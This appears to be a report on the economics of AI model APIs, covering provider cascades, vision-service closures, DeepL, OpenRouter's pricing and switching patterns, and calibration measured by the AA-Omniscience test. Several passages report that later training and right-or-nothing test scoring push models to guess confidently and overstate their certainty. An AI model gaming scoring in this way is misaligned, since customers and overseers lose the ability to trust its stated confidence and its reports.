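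Informative confidence scores helped the buyer but could reduce the revenue of the provider with the best model. To match Microsoft's accuracy on faces, the cascade spent $3.30 per 10,000 images instead of $10. Even if Microsoft received all $3.30, its revenue from the customer would fall by two thirds. This could happen without Microsoft changing its price, so the flat list prices in HAPI don't rule out a loss of business to cheaper services.

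The cheap model produced the score that made this possible, so a provider with a mediocre model and reliable scores could win all of a customer's easy cases and leave the leader only the hard ones. The leader could charge more for those, since the customer had already shown that the cheap answer wasn't good enough. But other strong providers could compete for them too, and the customer already had the labelled sample needed to compare providers.

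FrugalML needs confidence scores that are higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but they don't have to be strictly calibrated. If a service reports 95% confidence on answers that are right 85% of the time, the customer can see this in the labelled sample and set a higher minimum. Strict calibration matters more to a customer who has no labelled sample and must trust the scores as reported. Customers with a sample still have to keep it current, because an update like Microsoft's would make the old minimums useless.

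Combining providers also helps less when they fail on the same inputs. Two services that each get 20% of inputs wrong will both fail on only 4% if their mistakes are independent, but on the full 20% if their mistakes coincide exactly, in which case calling the second service doesn't help. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) used the HAPI records to study this and found that the services' failures overlapped more than chance would predict.

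### IBM and Microsoft retire their vision services

IBM sold an image service, Watson Visual Recognition, that let customers train their own classifiers by uploading examples of what they wanted it to recognise, according to IBM's documentation. A factory, for example, might have uploaded pictures of sound and cracked parts. IBM stopped customers from creating new instances on 7 January 2021 and planned to delete existing ones on 1 December, according to a company notice. As with fine-tuning at OpenAI, the classifier would have tied the factory to IBM only while the service lasted.

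Language models can't explain that decision, because the API OpenAI had opened a few months earlier handled only text. *azure updates 2025 10 24* (2025) records Microsoft's announcement in October 2025 that it would retire its Image Analysis service on 25 September 2028. Language models are a more plausible explanation here, because by 2025 a customer could show a picture to a general-purpose model and ask whether a parcel looked damaged, without training a classifier or choosing from a fixed list of labels. Microsoft's vision API had been the most accurate of the three on HAPI's large set of everyday photographs, so its lead in accuracy did not prevent the decision to retire it.

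IBM also moved into general-purpose models. By May 2025 it was directing customers of two older Google models to its own Granite models, Meta's Llama or models from the French company Mistral, according to IBM's *What's new for watsonx as a Service*. IBM is only an inference host for the Llama and Mistral models.

No public figures show how many customers changed provider before these closures, and none of the large companies reports its margin on prediction APIs. But the closures forced even satisfied customers to move.

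### DeepL's bet on translation quality

DeepL, based in Cologne, launched its translator in 2017 and competed with Google on quality. The company grew out of Linguee, a search engine for translations founded in 2009, according to Latka's *How DeepL hit $141.3M revenue and 500K customers in 2023*. DeepL sells both translator subscriptions and API access, so its results don't show how the API would do by itself.

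According to DeepL's own figures, reported by Speeda Edge, language experts prefer its translations 1.3 times as often as Google Translate's and 1.7 times as often as ChatGPT-4's. If the experts always picked a favourite, they chose DeepL about 57% of the time against Google and 63% against ChatGPT. OpenAI has since replaced that model several times. One of DeepL's investors, Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, also cites a study by the research firm Forrester in which DeepL cut translation time by 90%. That is weak evidence of a lead over rivals, since Google and ChatGPT also translate in seconds.

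DeepL's chief executive, Jarek Kutylowski, told O'Brien (2023), in *‘2023 was a tough year’*, that competition on quality had not changed, but that the pace of innovation had. DeepL kept growing after ChatGPT gave customers another way to translate. Its revenue rose from €55.1 million in 2022 to €156 million in 2024, an average of 68% a year, according to the company filings cited in Particle.news' *DeepL Cuts About 250 Jobs in AI-First Reorganization*. Investors valued the company at $2 billion in May 2024, according to heise's *Cologne AI translator DeepL lays off a quarter of its workforce*.

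But DeepL lost €75 million in 2024, spending nearly €1.50 for every euro it earned. On 7 May 2026 it announced cuts of about 250 jobs, a quarter of its staff. Kutylowski's letter, reprinted in full in UEPO's *Tief greifende Umstrukurierung* (2026), attributes the cuts to AI, which he said allowed smaller teams to do the same work. Eurofound's *DeepL* (2026), an entry in the EU agency's record of large job cuts, gives the aim as staying competitive. Neither account mentions lost customers, but losses on that scale gave DeepL reason to save money anyway. If each job cost €100,000 a year, the cuts would save €25 million a year, a third of the 2024 loss.

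In a press release about its expansion into Silicon Valley, DeepL said more than 200,000 business teams used its products. It had previously claimed over 100,000 businesses and other organisations as customers, but one business can have many teams, so the two figures don't show that its customer base doubled. Revenue for 2025 would be better evidence of whether improved language models have slowed its growth.

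DeepL is also putting more effort into live speech, which Kutylowski calls the next frontier. It hired the team from Mixhalo, an audio streaming company, and on 26 November 2026 it launched Aure v2, its fastest speech translation model so far (DeepL, 2026). A company whose lead in written translation is shrinking would have good reason to focus on live speech, because a one-second delay or a misheard name matters more in a live conversation than in a document. General-purpose models are also improving at speech, so any lead there may be temporary.

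DeepL now offers its translator inside ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot through the Model Context Protocol. A Claude user can have DeepL translate a contract, although Claude could translate it too. The integration lets DeepL reach its rivals' users, but they can compare the two translations before deciding whether to pay for DeepL's.

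## OpenRouter: many models behind one interface

OpenRouter is a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of language models through one request format. A developer who wants to try DeepSeek instead of Claude changes the model name in the request and keeps the same API key, code and billing account. Sellers on OpenRouter therefore differ mainly in their models and prices, which makes it a good place to test whether customers treat models as commodities.

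### How a request reaches a model

Customers buy credit in advance and send requests to OpenRouter, which forwards each one to a company that runs the chosen model. For a closed model, that company is the model's maker or a licensed partner. Anthropic, Google and Amazon all serve Claude, for example. An open-weight model may have 20 or more hosts. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenRouter can choose among these hosts by price, delay and speed, and that customers can name a second model to use if the first one fails.

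OpenRouter charges the host's price for tokens and adds a 5.5% fee when customers buy credit. Customers who bring their own key from a provider such as OpenAI pay 5%. The fee is a rough market price for a common interface with billing and backup. Someone who spends $1,000 a month on models pays $55 in fees, far less than it would cost to maintain several connections. A company that spends $10 million a year would pay about $550,000, enough to employ engineers to build the connections itself.

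### Start-ups on OpenRouter, larger firms on Azure

Most of OpenRouter's customers are small. Demirer and colleagues describe them as app developers, disproportionately young and close to start-ups. In late 2025, programming accounted for nearly half of the tokens, and technology questions and roleplay, in which people converse with invented characters, for about 15% each.

The study also examined larger firms, using records from Microsoft's Azure cloud for July 2023 to June 2025. Azure's model service processed about 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, roughly as many as OpenRouter handled in the whole year. OpenRouter's figures also leave out everything customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they don't measure market share. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so if they don't treat models as interchangeable, larger firms are unlikely to.

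### New releases and the customers they took

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked the daily use of 249 models from 11 January to 11 April 2025 and examined how use of established models changed when a new one arrived. If models were close substitutes, each successful release should have taken customers from its rivals.

Use of an existing model fell noticeably only when a newer model from the same family came out. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell at once, but GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash soon overtook the cheap, fast models that Fradkin compared it with, yet none of them lost ground. Before-and-after comparisons like these can mislead in such a fast-growing market, because a rival may lose customers without any visible drop if new customers replace them in the same week.

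Demirer and colleagues extended the analysis to the rest of 2025 and found the same pattern. Claude 4 Sonnet took its users mainly from Claude 3.7. In late August, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 won a large share of OpenRouter's traffic within a week, helped by a free offer in the coding app Roo Code. Claude 4 Sonnet's usage continued on its existing trend.

The leading models on OpenRouter changed quickly in 2025. The ten most used models in December handled about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens that month. They had handled about 30% in September and none in February, when none of them existed. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the ranking of developers at some point in the year.

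The evidence for multi-homing is weaker than it first appears. Fradkin found that two coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, and two chat apps each sent substantial traffic to several models. But each app has many users, and each user may favour a single model. The Azure records follow individual firms, and the share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of those firms still sent over 90% of their tokens to one model. OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure at the time, so many firms that used two models probably had only one provider.

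### A thousandfold fall in price

To compare prices at a fixed level of quality, Demirer and colleagues used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines eight public benchmarks. They tracked the price of the cheapest model at each score over time. For a score like GPT-4's, the price fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, halving roughly every two and a half months. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens at its launch in March 2023, and a thousandth of that is 3 cents. The 2026 version in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, drops the Azure data but again reports a roughly thousandfold fall.

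Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports a much slower decline. In that study, prices halved every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models, while flagship prices showed no steady trend. At the rate for cheap models, prices would fall by a factor of only 3.5 in two years. The estimates are based on 62 price records and fit them loosely.

The two studies also measure different things. Du counts any model priced above $5 per million input tokens as a flagship, so a model as good as GPT-4 that costs $2 is excluded and can't lower the flagship average. Du's figures therefore describe what a buyer pays to stay in the same price bracket as the models in it improve. Demirer and colleagues better measure the price of a fixed ability, though they follow only the cheapest model at each score, which may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

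Customers used the savings to move to better models while paying about the same per token. The average price paid on OpenRouter stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens throughout 2025, before any discount for caching. Over the same period, the index score of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44.

Developers of closed models rarely cut a model's price once it was on sale. Weighted by use, their prices changed in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. New models often launched at their predecessor's price, as Claude 4 Sonnet did after Claude 3.7. So Anthropic could hold its price as long as it kept replacing the model. None of these studies has data on costs, so they can't show what happened to margins.

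### Why pay for a closed model?

In December 2025, Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models. Among models with the same benchmark score and similar age and features, open-weight models were about 87% cheaper than closed ones. They compared open and closed models from the same developer, so the developer's reputation can't explain the difference. Competition between hosts probably does, since anyone with enough chips can sell an open-weight model, while only sellers approved by the developer can offer a closed one.

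Most usage still went to closed models. Demirer and colleagues describe the open-weight share of tokens as consistently below 30%, but their weekly figures rise from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and return to 25% in December. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens by staff of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, reports that the share settled at roughly 30%.

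The gap between closed and open models was much wider in spending than in tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites average mid-2025 prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. At those prices, open models with 30% of the tokens receive 5% of the spending.

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, attributes the premium to reliability, integration and the cost of migrating. That cost seems unlikely to be the main reason, because it is lowest on OpenRouter and new customers don't face it. OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew 14-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, so about 93% of the later volume was added during the year. Closed models from the four leading US developers had 64% of tokens at the start of that period and 62% at the end. If customers had stayed mainly because their existing code was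 hard to migrate, that share should have fallen further as new work arrived.

Some evidence suggests that habit keeps users with a model. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by the month in which they first tried a model. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month. Most had left by then, but the share who stayed was well above that for people who started later. The researchers call this the "glass slipper" effect and argue that the first model to solve a customer's problem keeps that customer even after rivals catch up. But people who adopt a new model on release may simply be heavier users with more demanding work.

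Trust matters to banks, hospitals and public bodies, which need a supplier they can hold to a contract. Chinese developers face a further objection because Chinese law can compel companies to cooperate with state intelligence. A customer can partly address that concern by using a host outside China. Azure sold open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek on Microsoft's own servers, but they did not become widely used there during the period Demirer and colleagues studied. Many firms had presumably come to Azure for OpenAI's models, so this is only modest evidence against trust as the explanation.

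Differences in quality that benchmarks miss explain more. In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark without its reasoning mode, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Programmers still used Claude more, and Fradkin wondered whether it was better in ways the benchmark did not capture or just better integrated with coding tools.

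A very small difference in quality can justify a large difference in price. At Taboga's average prices, the job from the first section, with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, costs 12 cents on a closed model and 1.5 cents on an open one, a saving of just under 11 cents. If a mistake costs $50 to repair, one extra mistake in every 470 jobs cancels the open model's saving. Customers can't easily detect such a small gap. If the closed model gets 5% of jobs wrong, they would need to check about 170,000 answers from each model. The benchmark index can't reveal the gap either, because two models with the same score can easily differ by that much on a particular company's work.

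When a mistake costs $1, the open model can make almost 11 more mistakes per 100 jobs and still be the better buy. Customers divided their work roughly as this would predict. Aubakirova and colleagues found that roleplay, where a poor line does little harm, made up 52% of the tokens on open-weight models. Programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's tokens, and Anthropic received more than 60% of spending on programming for most of the period. Open models also tend to have looser content filters, which helped them in roleplay independently of price.

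The idea that customers pay more for models where mistakes are expensive works well for code but less well for professional work in general. Mistakes in legal work can be expensive, but OpenRouter's customers paid an average of only 16 cents per million input tokens for legal tasks in late 2025, about the same as for translation. Some of those tasks may have been bulk sorting of documents, where a person checks the result.

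Aubakirova and colleagues conclude more broadly that demand hardly responds to price. They base this on a chart of price against use, on which a model that costs 10% less has only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. That conclusion doesn't follow from the chart, since expensive models are usually better. An expensive model may have many customers because it is good, and it might have had many more at a lower price.

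### Lindy leaves Claude

Some customers did find the saving worth a complete move. Lindy, a start-up, reportedly switched all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, according to Taboga. If its annual bill was $4 million and DeepSeek cost 90% less, it would recover $500,000 of engineering and testing costs in about seven weeks. A firm with an annual bill of $4,000 would need almost 17 months to recover a migration cost of $5,000.

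Lindy resembles Uber, which was large enough to justify connecting to Twilio's rivals. But Uber split its messages between suppliers, while Lindy moved everything. The report leaves out whether Lindy's answers got worse, so the report is better evidence about the switching cost *s* than about the quality gap Δ. For a customer of Lindy's size, *s* was clearly small compared with the price difference.

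### One model, many hosts

OpenRouter also allows a stricter test of the commodity argument. When 20 companies host the same open-weight model, customers get the same weights through the same interface, and only the hosts differ. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 hosts on OpenRouter by December 2025, up from 27 in November 2024. At least ten hosts served each of the 14 most widely hosted open models.

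Prices should then have converged. They did for closed models, probably because developers' contracts require it, but they varied widely for open models. The spread, measured as the standard deviation of the hosts' prices divided by their average, reached 1.7 in some cases. Ten hosts would produce a spread of 1.7 if nine charged 20 cents and the tenth charged $2.80.

Hosts also varied in speed. On a typical day between March and December 2025, about a quarter of hosts started answering within 1.5 times the delay of the fastest host for the same model, but 14% took more than five times as long as the fastest. Once they started, 14% of hosts produced tokens more than five times as fast as the slowest. An answer of 15,000 tokens takes five minutes at 50 tokens a second and one minute at 250. Hosts with faster output tended to charge more, but price had no clear relation to the initial delay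 or to the amount of text a host accepted.

Demirer and colleagues then estimated how much business a host gains by cutting its price. They used 32,539 daily observations of open-weight models and compared hosts of the same model on the same day, which removes the effect of the model's popularity. They also allowed for lasting differences between hosts, such as reputation. They found a price elasticity of −1.11, so a host that cut its price by 10% could expect about 12% more tokens and about 1% more revenue.

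That is a very weak response for an identical model. In the Bertrand example, a seller who undercuts by one cent wins every customer. Taken literally, an elasticity of −1.11 would let a host charge about ten times its running cost, since the profit-maximising price is the cost multiplied by 1.11/(1.11 − 1). Rivals with the same weights would soon undercut that price. The estimate more likely reflects how slowly customers react to day-to-day price changes. It is also imprecise, with a plausible range from about −0.7 to −1.5, and some of the response comes from OpenRouter's routing software rather than customers' choices.

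Customers may also have had good reason not to pursue the lowest price, because two hosts can sell different products under the same model name. The first cause is quantisation, a form of compression that stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits. DeepSeek R1's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes of memory at eight bits each and about 336 at four bits, so a host using four bits needs fewer chips and has a lower running cost *c*.

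The saving comes from rounding the model's weights. Eight bits can represent 256 values and four bits only 16. If the values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a weight of 0.300 becomes 0.302 at eight bits and 0.333 at four. Real systems use better-chosen values, and most answers barely change, but small errors can add up over a long task. Suppose a model takes 100 steps to fix a program and any wrong step ruins the result. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. If compression raises the error rate to 0.5%, it succeeds only 61% of the time.

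The second cause is a faulty template. OpenAI's servers turn a customer's list of messages into the single text that its models take as input. With an open-weight model, each host has to do this itself, following a template from the developer that puts special markers at the start of each speaker's turn. If the host's software leaves out the marker that opens the model's turn, the model may continue the customer's message instead of answering it. The host also has to convert the model's reply. When the reply contains a request to look up an order, the host has to recognise it and return it as a tool call. Otherwise the customer receives ordinary text, the lookup never happens, and the customer is likely to blame the model.

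Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2, tested for such faults in 2025. It sent the same requests to its own API and to outside hosts, then compared how often the model called a tool and whether each call had the required structure. Some hosts returned malformed calls far more often than Moonshot's own service did. Moonshot competes with these hosts, so it had an interest in the result, but it published the test for others to run. The test measures how closely a host agrees with Moonshot's service on tool calls, not how accurate its answers are.

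Running a model well is therefore a skill that customers can't acquire by downloading the weights, which supports Azoulay and colleagues' view of serving capacity as a complementary asset. Faults like these may also have contributed to the low share of open-weight models, since a developer who tries one through a bad host may go back to Claude without learning that another host would have worked. Sorting hosts by price makes this more likely, because a host that compresses a model heavily can charge the least.

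### What changed in 2026

The preference for closed models did not last, at least when use is measured in tokens. Taboga estimated the weekly use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on OpenRouter at three dates.

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Closed models of the four developers (trillions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
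| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Use of the four companies' closed models almost tripled in the first half of 2026, while use of everything else grew nearly 16-fold. Most of the change therefore came from new work that went to other models, though these totals don't show how many existing customers left. The speed of the change weakens explanations of the earlier preference based on Chinese law, which did not change in those six months, or on customers' habits, which are unlikely to have changed that quickly. Better open models, or a surge in tasks where cheap tokens matter most, fit the timing more easily.

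By the week to 22 November the total had reached 210 trillion tokens. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), six of the nine most used models were Chinese and together handled 111 trillion. Chinese and open-weight models are not the same group, since one of the three American models in the top nine, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, belongs to a family whose weights Nvidia publishes.

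Turnover remained as fast as in 2025. Models from Xiaomi and StepFun ranked third and fourth in the week to 11 October (Chu, 2026, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*), but neither appears in the top ten of OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December. New models also still displaced their predecessors. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash led that October week with 41 trillion tokens. An updated version took the lead later that month, and by late November it was at 65 trillion while the original had fallen to 15 trillion.

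Spending followed a different pattern. 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, gives figures for writing and changing code, the type of task on which customers spent most. Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of that money, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 10.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 6.4% and the updated DeepSeek model 5.2%, although the DeepSeek model handled far more tokens across OpenRouter than any of the others. The commodity argument predicts that a leader can charge for quality where mistakes are expensive, and customers still paid most for it there, but Moonshot, an open-weight developer, now held second place.

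Kimi also shows how the discount had changed. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. It scored close to Claude Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis index. Taboga lists the cost of running each model through the whole index, a figure that reflects how many tokens the model uses to reach its answers.

| Model | Weights | Output price per million tokens | Cost of the full test |
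|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6.00 | $640 |

Kimi K3 was 35% cheaper than Opus 4.8, a much smaller discount than the 87% of December 2025. Its output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it used so many of them that the test cost only 29% less. It was also the slowest model in the table. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until Kimi K3 arrived, still cost about 80% less than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but xAI's closed Grok 4.5 was even cheaper. By mid-2026, a large discount was a sign that a model was somewhat less capable than the best, whether or not its weights were open.

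Moonshot could charge that much partly because few rivals matched its model. It then had to pause new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Meanwhile, providers of closed models made several price cuts in the summer and autumn of 2026. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, costs a fifth less per token than Opus 4.8 did in July.

The most expensive part of the market was as unsettled as the rest. In early December, after the launch of Gemini 4 Neon, OpenRouter customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year. Google's share of the two companies' combined total rose by more than ten percentage points in a week, to 51.5%, according to Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026). There was no clear sign that Anthropic's customers had left. Weekly use of Claude Opus 5.5 rose by 46% at about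 the same time, according to OpenRouter's ranking, and Claude's traffic had held steady when Google launched Gemini 2.0 Flash in early 2025.

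## Calibration and the AA-Omniscience test: what reliable confidence is worth

OpenRouter's customers spent most on tasks where mistakes are expensive. A model can be worth more for such work because it makes fewer mistakes, or because it shows which of its answers are likely to be wrong, so that a person can check only those. The second ability depends on calibration, which, according to the commodity argument, is one of the things rivals can't cheaply reproduce.

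### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy, is expected calibration error, or ECE. A tester sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *N* is the total number of answers and *n*ᵦ is the number in group *b*. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 26 are right. Its accuracy is 80% in the first group and 65% in the second, so the gaps are 10 and 5 percentage points. The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

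Calibration is separate from accuracy and from discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that is right 74% of the time and reports 74% confidence on every answer has an ECE of zero, but a customer can't use its scores to decide which answers to check. Abstention, or declining to answer, is a choice about what to do with low confidence, so two models with identical confidence can abstain at different confidence levels.

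### A $5 check and a $100 mistake

Suppose a company uses a model to read the amounts on invoices. Each uncaught mistake costs $100. A person can check an answer for $5 and always corrects any mistake. If the model is right with probability *p*, accepting its answer has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × $100. That is less than $5 when *p* is above 95%, so the company accepts answers above 95% confidence and checks the others. This is Chow's reject rule, which *To Make, or to Buy* (Parikh, 2026) uses to analyse when a cheap model should pass a question on.

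The table compares three models that each get 91.2% of 100 answers right.

| Model | Reported confidence | Answers checked | Expected mistakes missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% on 80 answers, 60% on 20, both correct | 20 | 0.8 | $180 |
| B | 91.2% on every answer | 100 | 0 | $500 |
| C | 99% on every answer | 0 | 8.8 | $880 |

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only A separates the safe answers from the doubtful ones, which saves the company $320 compared with B. Model C costs the company $380 more than B because its overconfidence leads the company to skip checks that would have saved more than they cost.

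In the pricing rule, the quality gap Δ between A and B is $3.20 per answer, although they are equally accurate. That is large compared with the price of model output, since the job in the first section costs 50 cents on Claude Opus 5.5. A model that reported the same confidence on every answer would need to be right 98.2% of the time to match A's total of $180.

When a check costs $5, Model A saves the company money compared with Model B only if a mistake costs between $12.50 and $500. Below that range, the company would accept every answer from either model, and above it, even a 1% risk of a mistake justifies a check.

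### How training can damage calibration

The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, encourages calibration. If similar passages continue one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time, the model minimises its penalty by assigning those probabilities. Later stages reward complete answers that people prefer or that score well on tests, and a confident guess may be rewarded more than an admission of doubt.

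OpenAI measured this effect in its 2023 GPT-4 technical report. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the model's ECE was 0.7 percentage points before the later training and 7.4 points after it. The test used the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to the answer letters, so it didn't show whether the model also expressed too much confidence in words.

GPT-4 is now mostly of historical interest, but one likely cause of the problem remains. Many tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this teaches models to guess. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer earns none, so a model gets a higher average score by always guessing.

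A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*). With a one-point penalty, that threshold is 50%. The invoice company would want a model to abstain below 95%, which requires a penalty of 19 points.

### What AA-Omniscience counts

Artificial Analysis built its AA-Omniscience test around a one-point penalty for wrong answers. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. Models have to answer from memory, without search tools or documents, and are instructed that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

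Another model grades each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The test also reports a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model gets right and measures how often it gives a wrong answer on the rest. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 20 wrong and 2 partly right, and declines the other 18. Its hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50%, although only 20 of the 82 answers it attempted, or 24%, were wrong.

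The GPT-6.2 Astra figure below is from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the other three are from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Each model ran at its highest available reasoning setting.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Standard price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | $8 / $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | $4 / $20 |
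| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | $4 / $20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | $4 / $20 |

The models that guess most also answer more questions correctly. Among the models tested, only Claude Fable 5.2 got more right than GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5's main score of 48 implies that it got about 65 questions in 100 right and 17 wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58 right and about 5 wrong, and Gemini 4 Argon got 48 right and 2 wrong.

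The best model for a customer therefore depends on the cost of a mistake. The next table shows the cost of 100 such questions if a person answers each one that the model declines or gets only partly right, at $5 each. It excludes the price of the model and assumes that the company accepts every other answer.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
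| $5 | $170 | $210 | $260 |
| $20 | $430 | $280 | $290 |
| $100 | $1,820 | $650 | $460 |

Claude Opus 5.5 is the cheapest choice when a wrong answer costs less than about $8, and Gemini 4 Argon is the cheapest when it costs more than about $25. At $100 per wrong answer, Argon costs a quarter as much as Opus despite answering fewer questions correctly. But paying a person to check all 100 answers would cost $500, so even Argon saves the company little. The test questions are unusually hard, and any of these models should make fewer mistakes if the company lets it search for facts.

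### Guessing and calibration are different

A perfectly calibrated model can have a hallucination rate of 100%. Suppose it has a 50% chance of being right on every question, reports 50% confidence each time, and always answers. It gets half the questions wrong, and every question it fails to answer correctly counts as a hallucination. If the same model declined every question, its rate would be zero, even though its knowledge and calibration would be the same.

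A low rate can therefore mean that a model declines the questions it would get wrong, or merely that it declines often. In a September 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that few companies would choose for its knowledge. The main score partly corrects for this by rewarding right answers, but a model that declined every question would have scored zero, enough for fourth place among the 36 models in the original study.

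The rate also depends on the questions. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon's rate at 15%. A month later it was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's had barely moved, from 51% to 50%. In between, Artificial Analysis had introduced a new version of the test, which removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Argon may have lost points on the old version's faulty questions, but the published averages don't show whether it did.

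The best model also depends on the customer's subject. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.1 Opus had the best main score in law and software, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. A hospital that chose Claude 4.1 Opus because it led overall would have missed Grok 4's higher score in health.

Training seems to affect guessing more than size does. Among the open-weight models in the 2025 study, larger ones knew more but did not consistently guess less. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after a week, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that the guessing rate fell from 60% to 54% while accuracy rose by eight points. OpenAI therefore didn't have to give up knowledge to reduce guessing.

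### Do buyers pay for restraint?

Providers do not appear to charge more for models that guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra costs twice as much per token as the other three models in the table and has the highest hallucination rate. Google set the same standard price for Gemini 4 Carbon as Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5, then halved it as a launch offer. When GPT-6.1 Sol replaced its predecessor, OpenAI left the list price unchanged and increased the discount on cached text.

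Older models show the same pattern. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post from June, gives rates from the earlier version of the test of 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 48% for Claude Fable 5. The more a model guessed, the higher its output price was the following month. Customers who paid more for Fable 5 were presumably paying for its greater ability. The 2025 study did find that models with higher main scores tended to cost more to run, but that score rewards knowledge as well as restraint.

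Usage figures weakly support the same conclusion. For code, OpenRouter's customers spent more than three times as much on Claude Opus 5.5 as on Gemini 4 Carbon, but Google had released Carbon only in late October, at first to selected users. DeepSeek's V4 Pro had a hallucination rate of 94% in June, and by the autumn the most used model on OpenRouter was also from DeepSeek, though it was a different and very cheap one. Neither comparison separates the effect of guessing from the effects of price and ability.

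One reason for the lack of a premium may be that so much of the spending is on programming. Artificial Analysis (2025) notes that models should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail can be useful when writing code. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works. If an automatic test costs 5 cents and catches every mistake, checking 100 answers costs $5, so a confidence score can save at most $5. The same score could save hundreds of dollars when a person has to check each answer, as in the invoice example.

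Customers may also have trouble comparing providers. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it advertised a hallucination rate for the model. Fortune (2026) found that the figure on the launch page was 4.2% in early archived copies and 2% a few hours later, and that OpenAI kept revising it. The company said its corrections gave the best estimate of the model's performance. That month, Artificial Analysis put the model's rate at 51%, using its own difficult questions and counting only those the model failed to answer correctly. The two percentages measure different things, but a customer who sees only the label "hallucination rate" could not tell.

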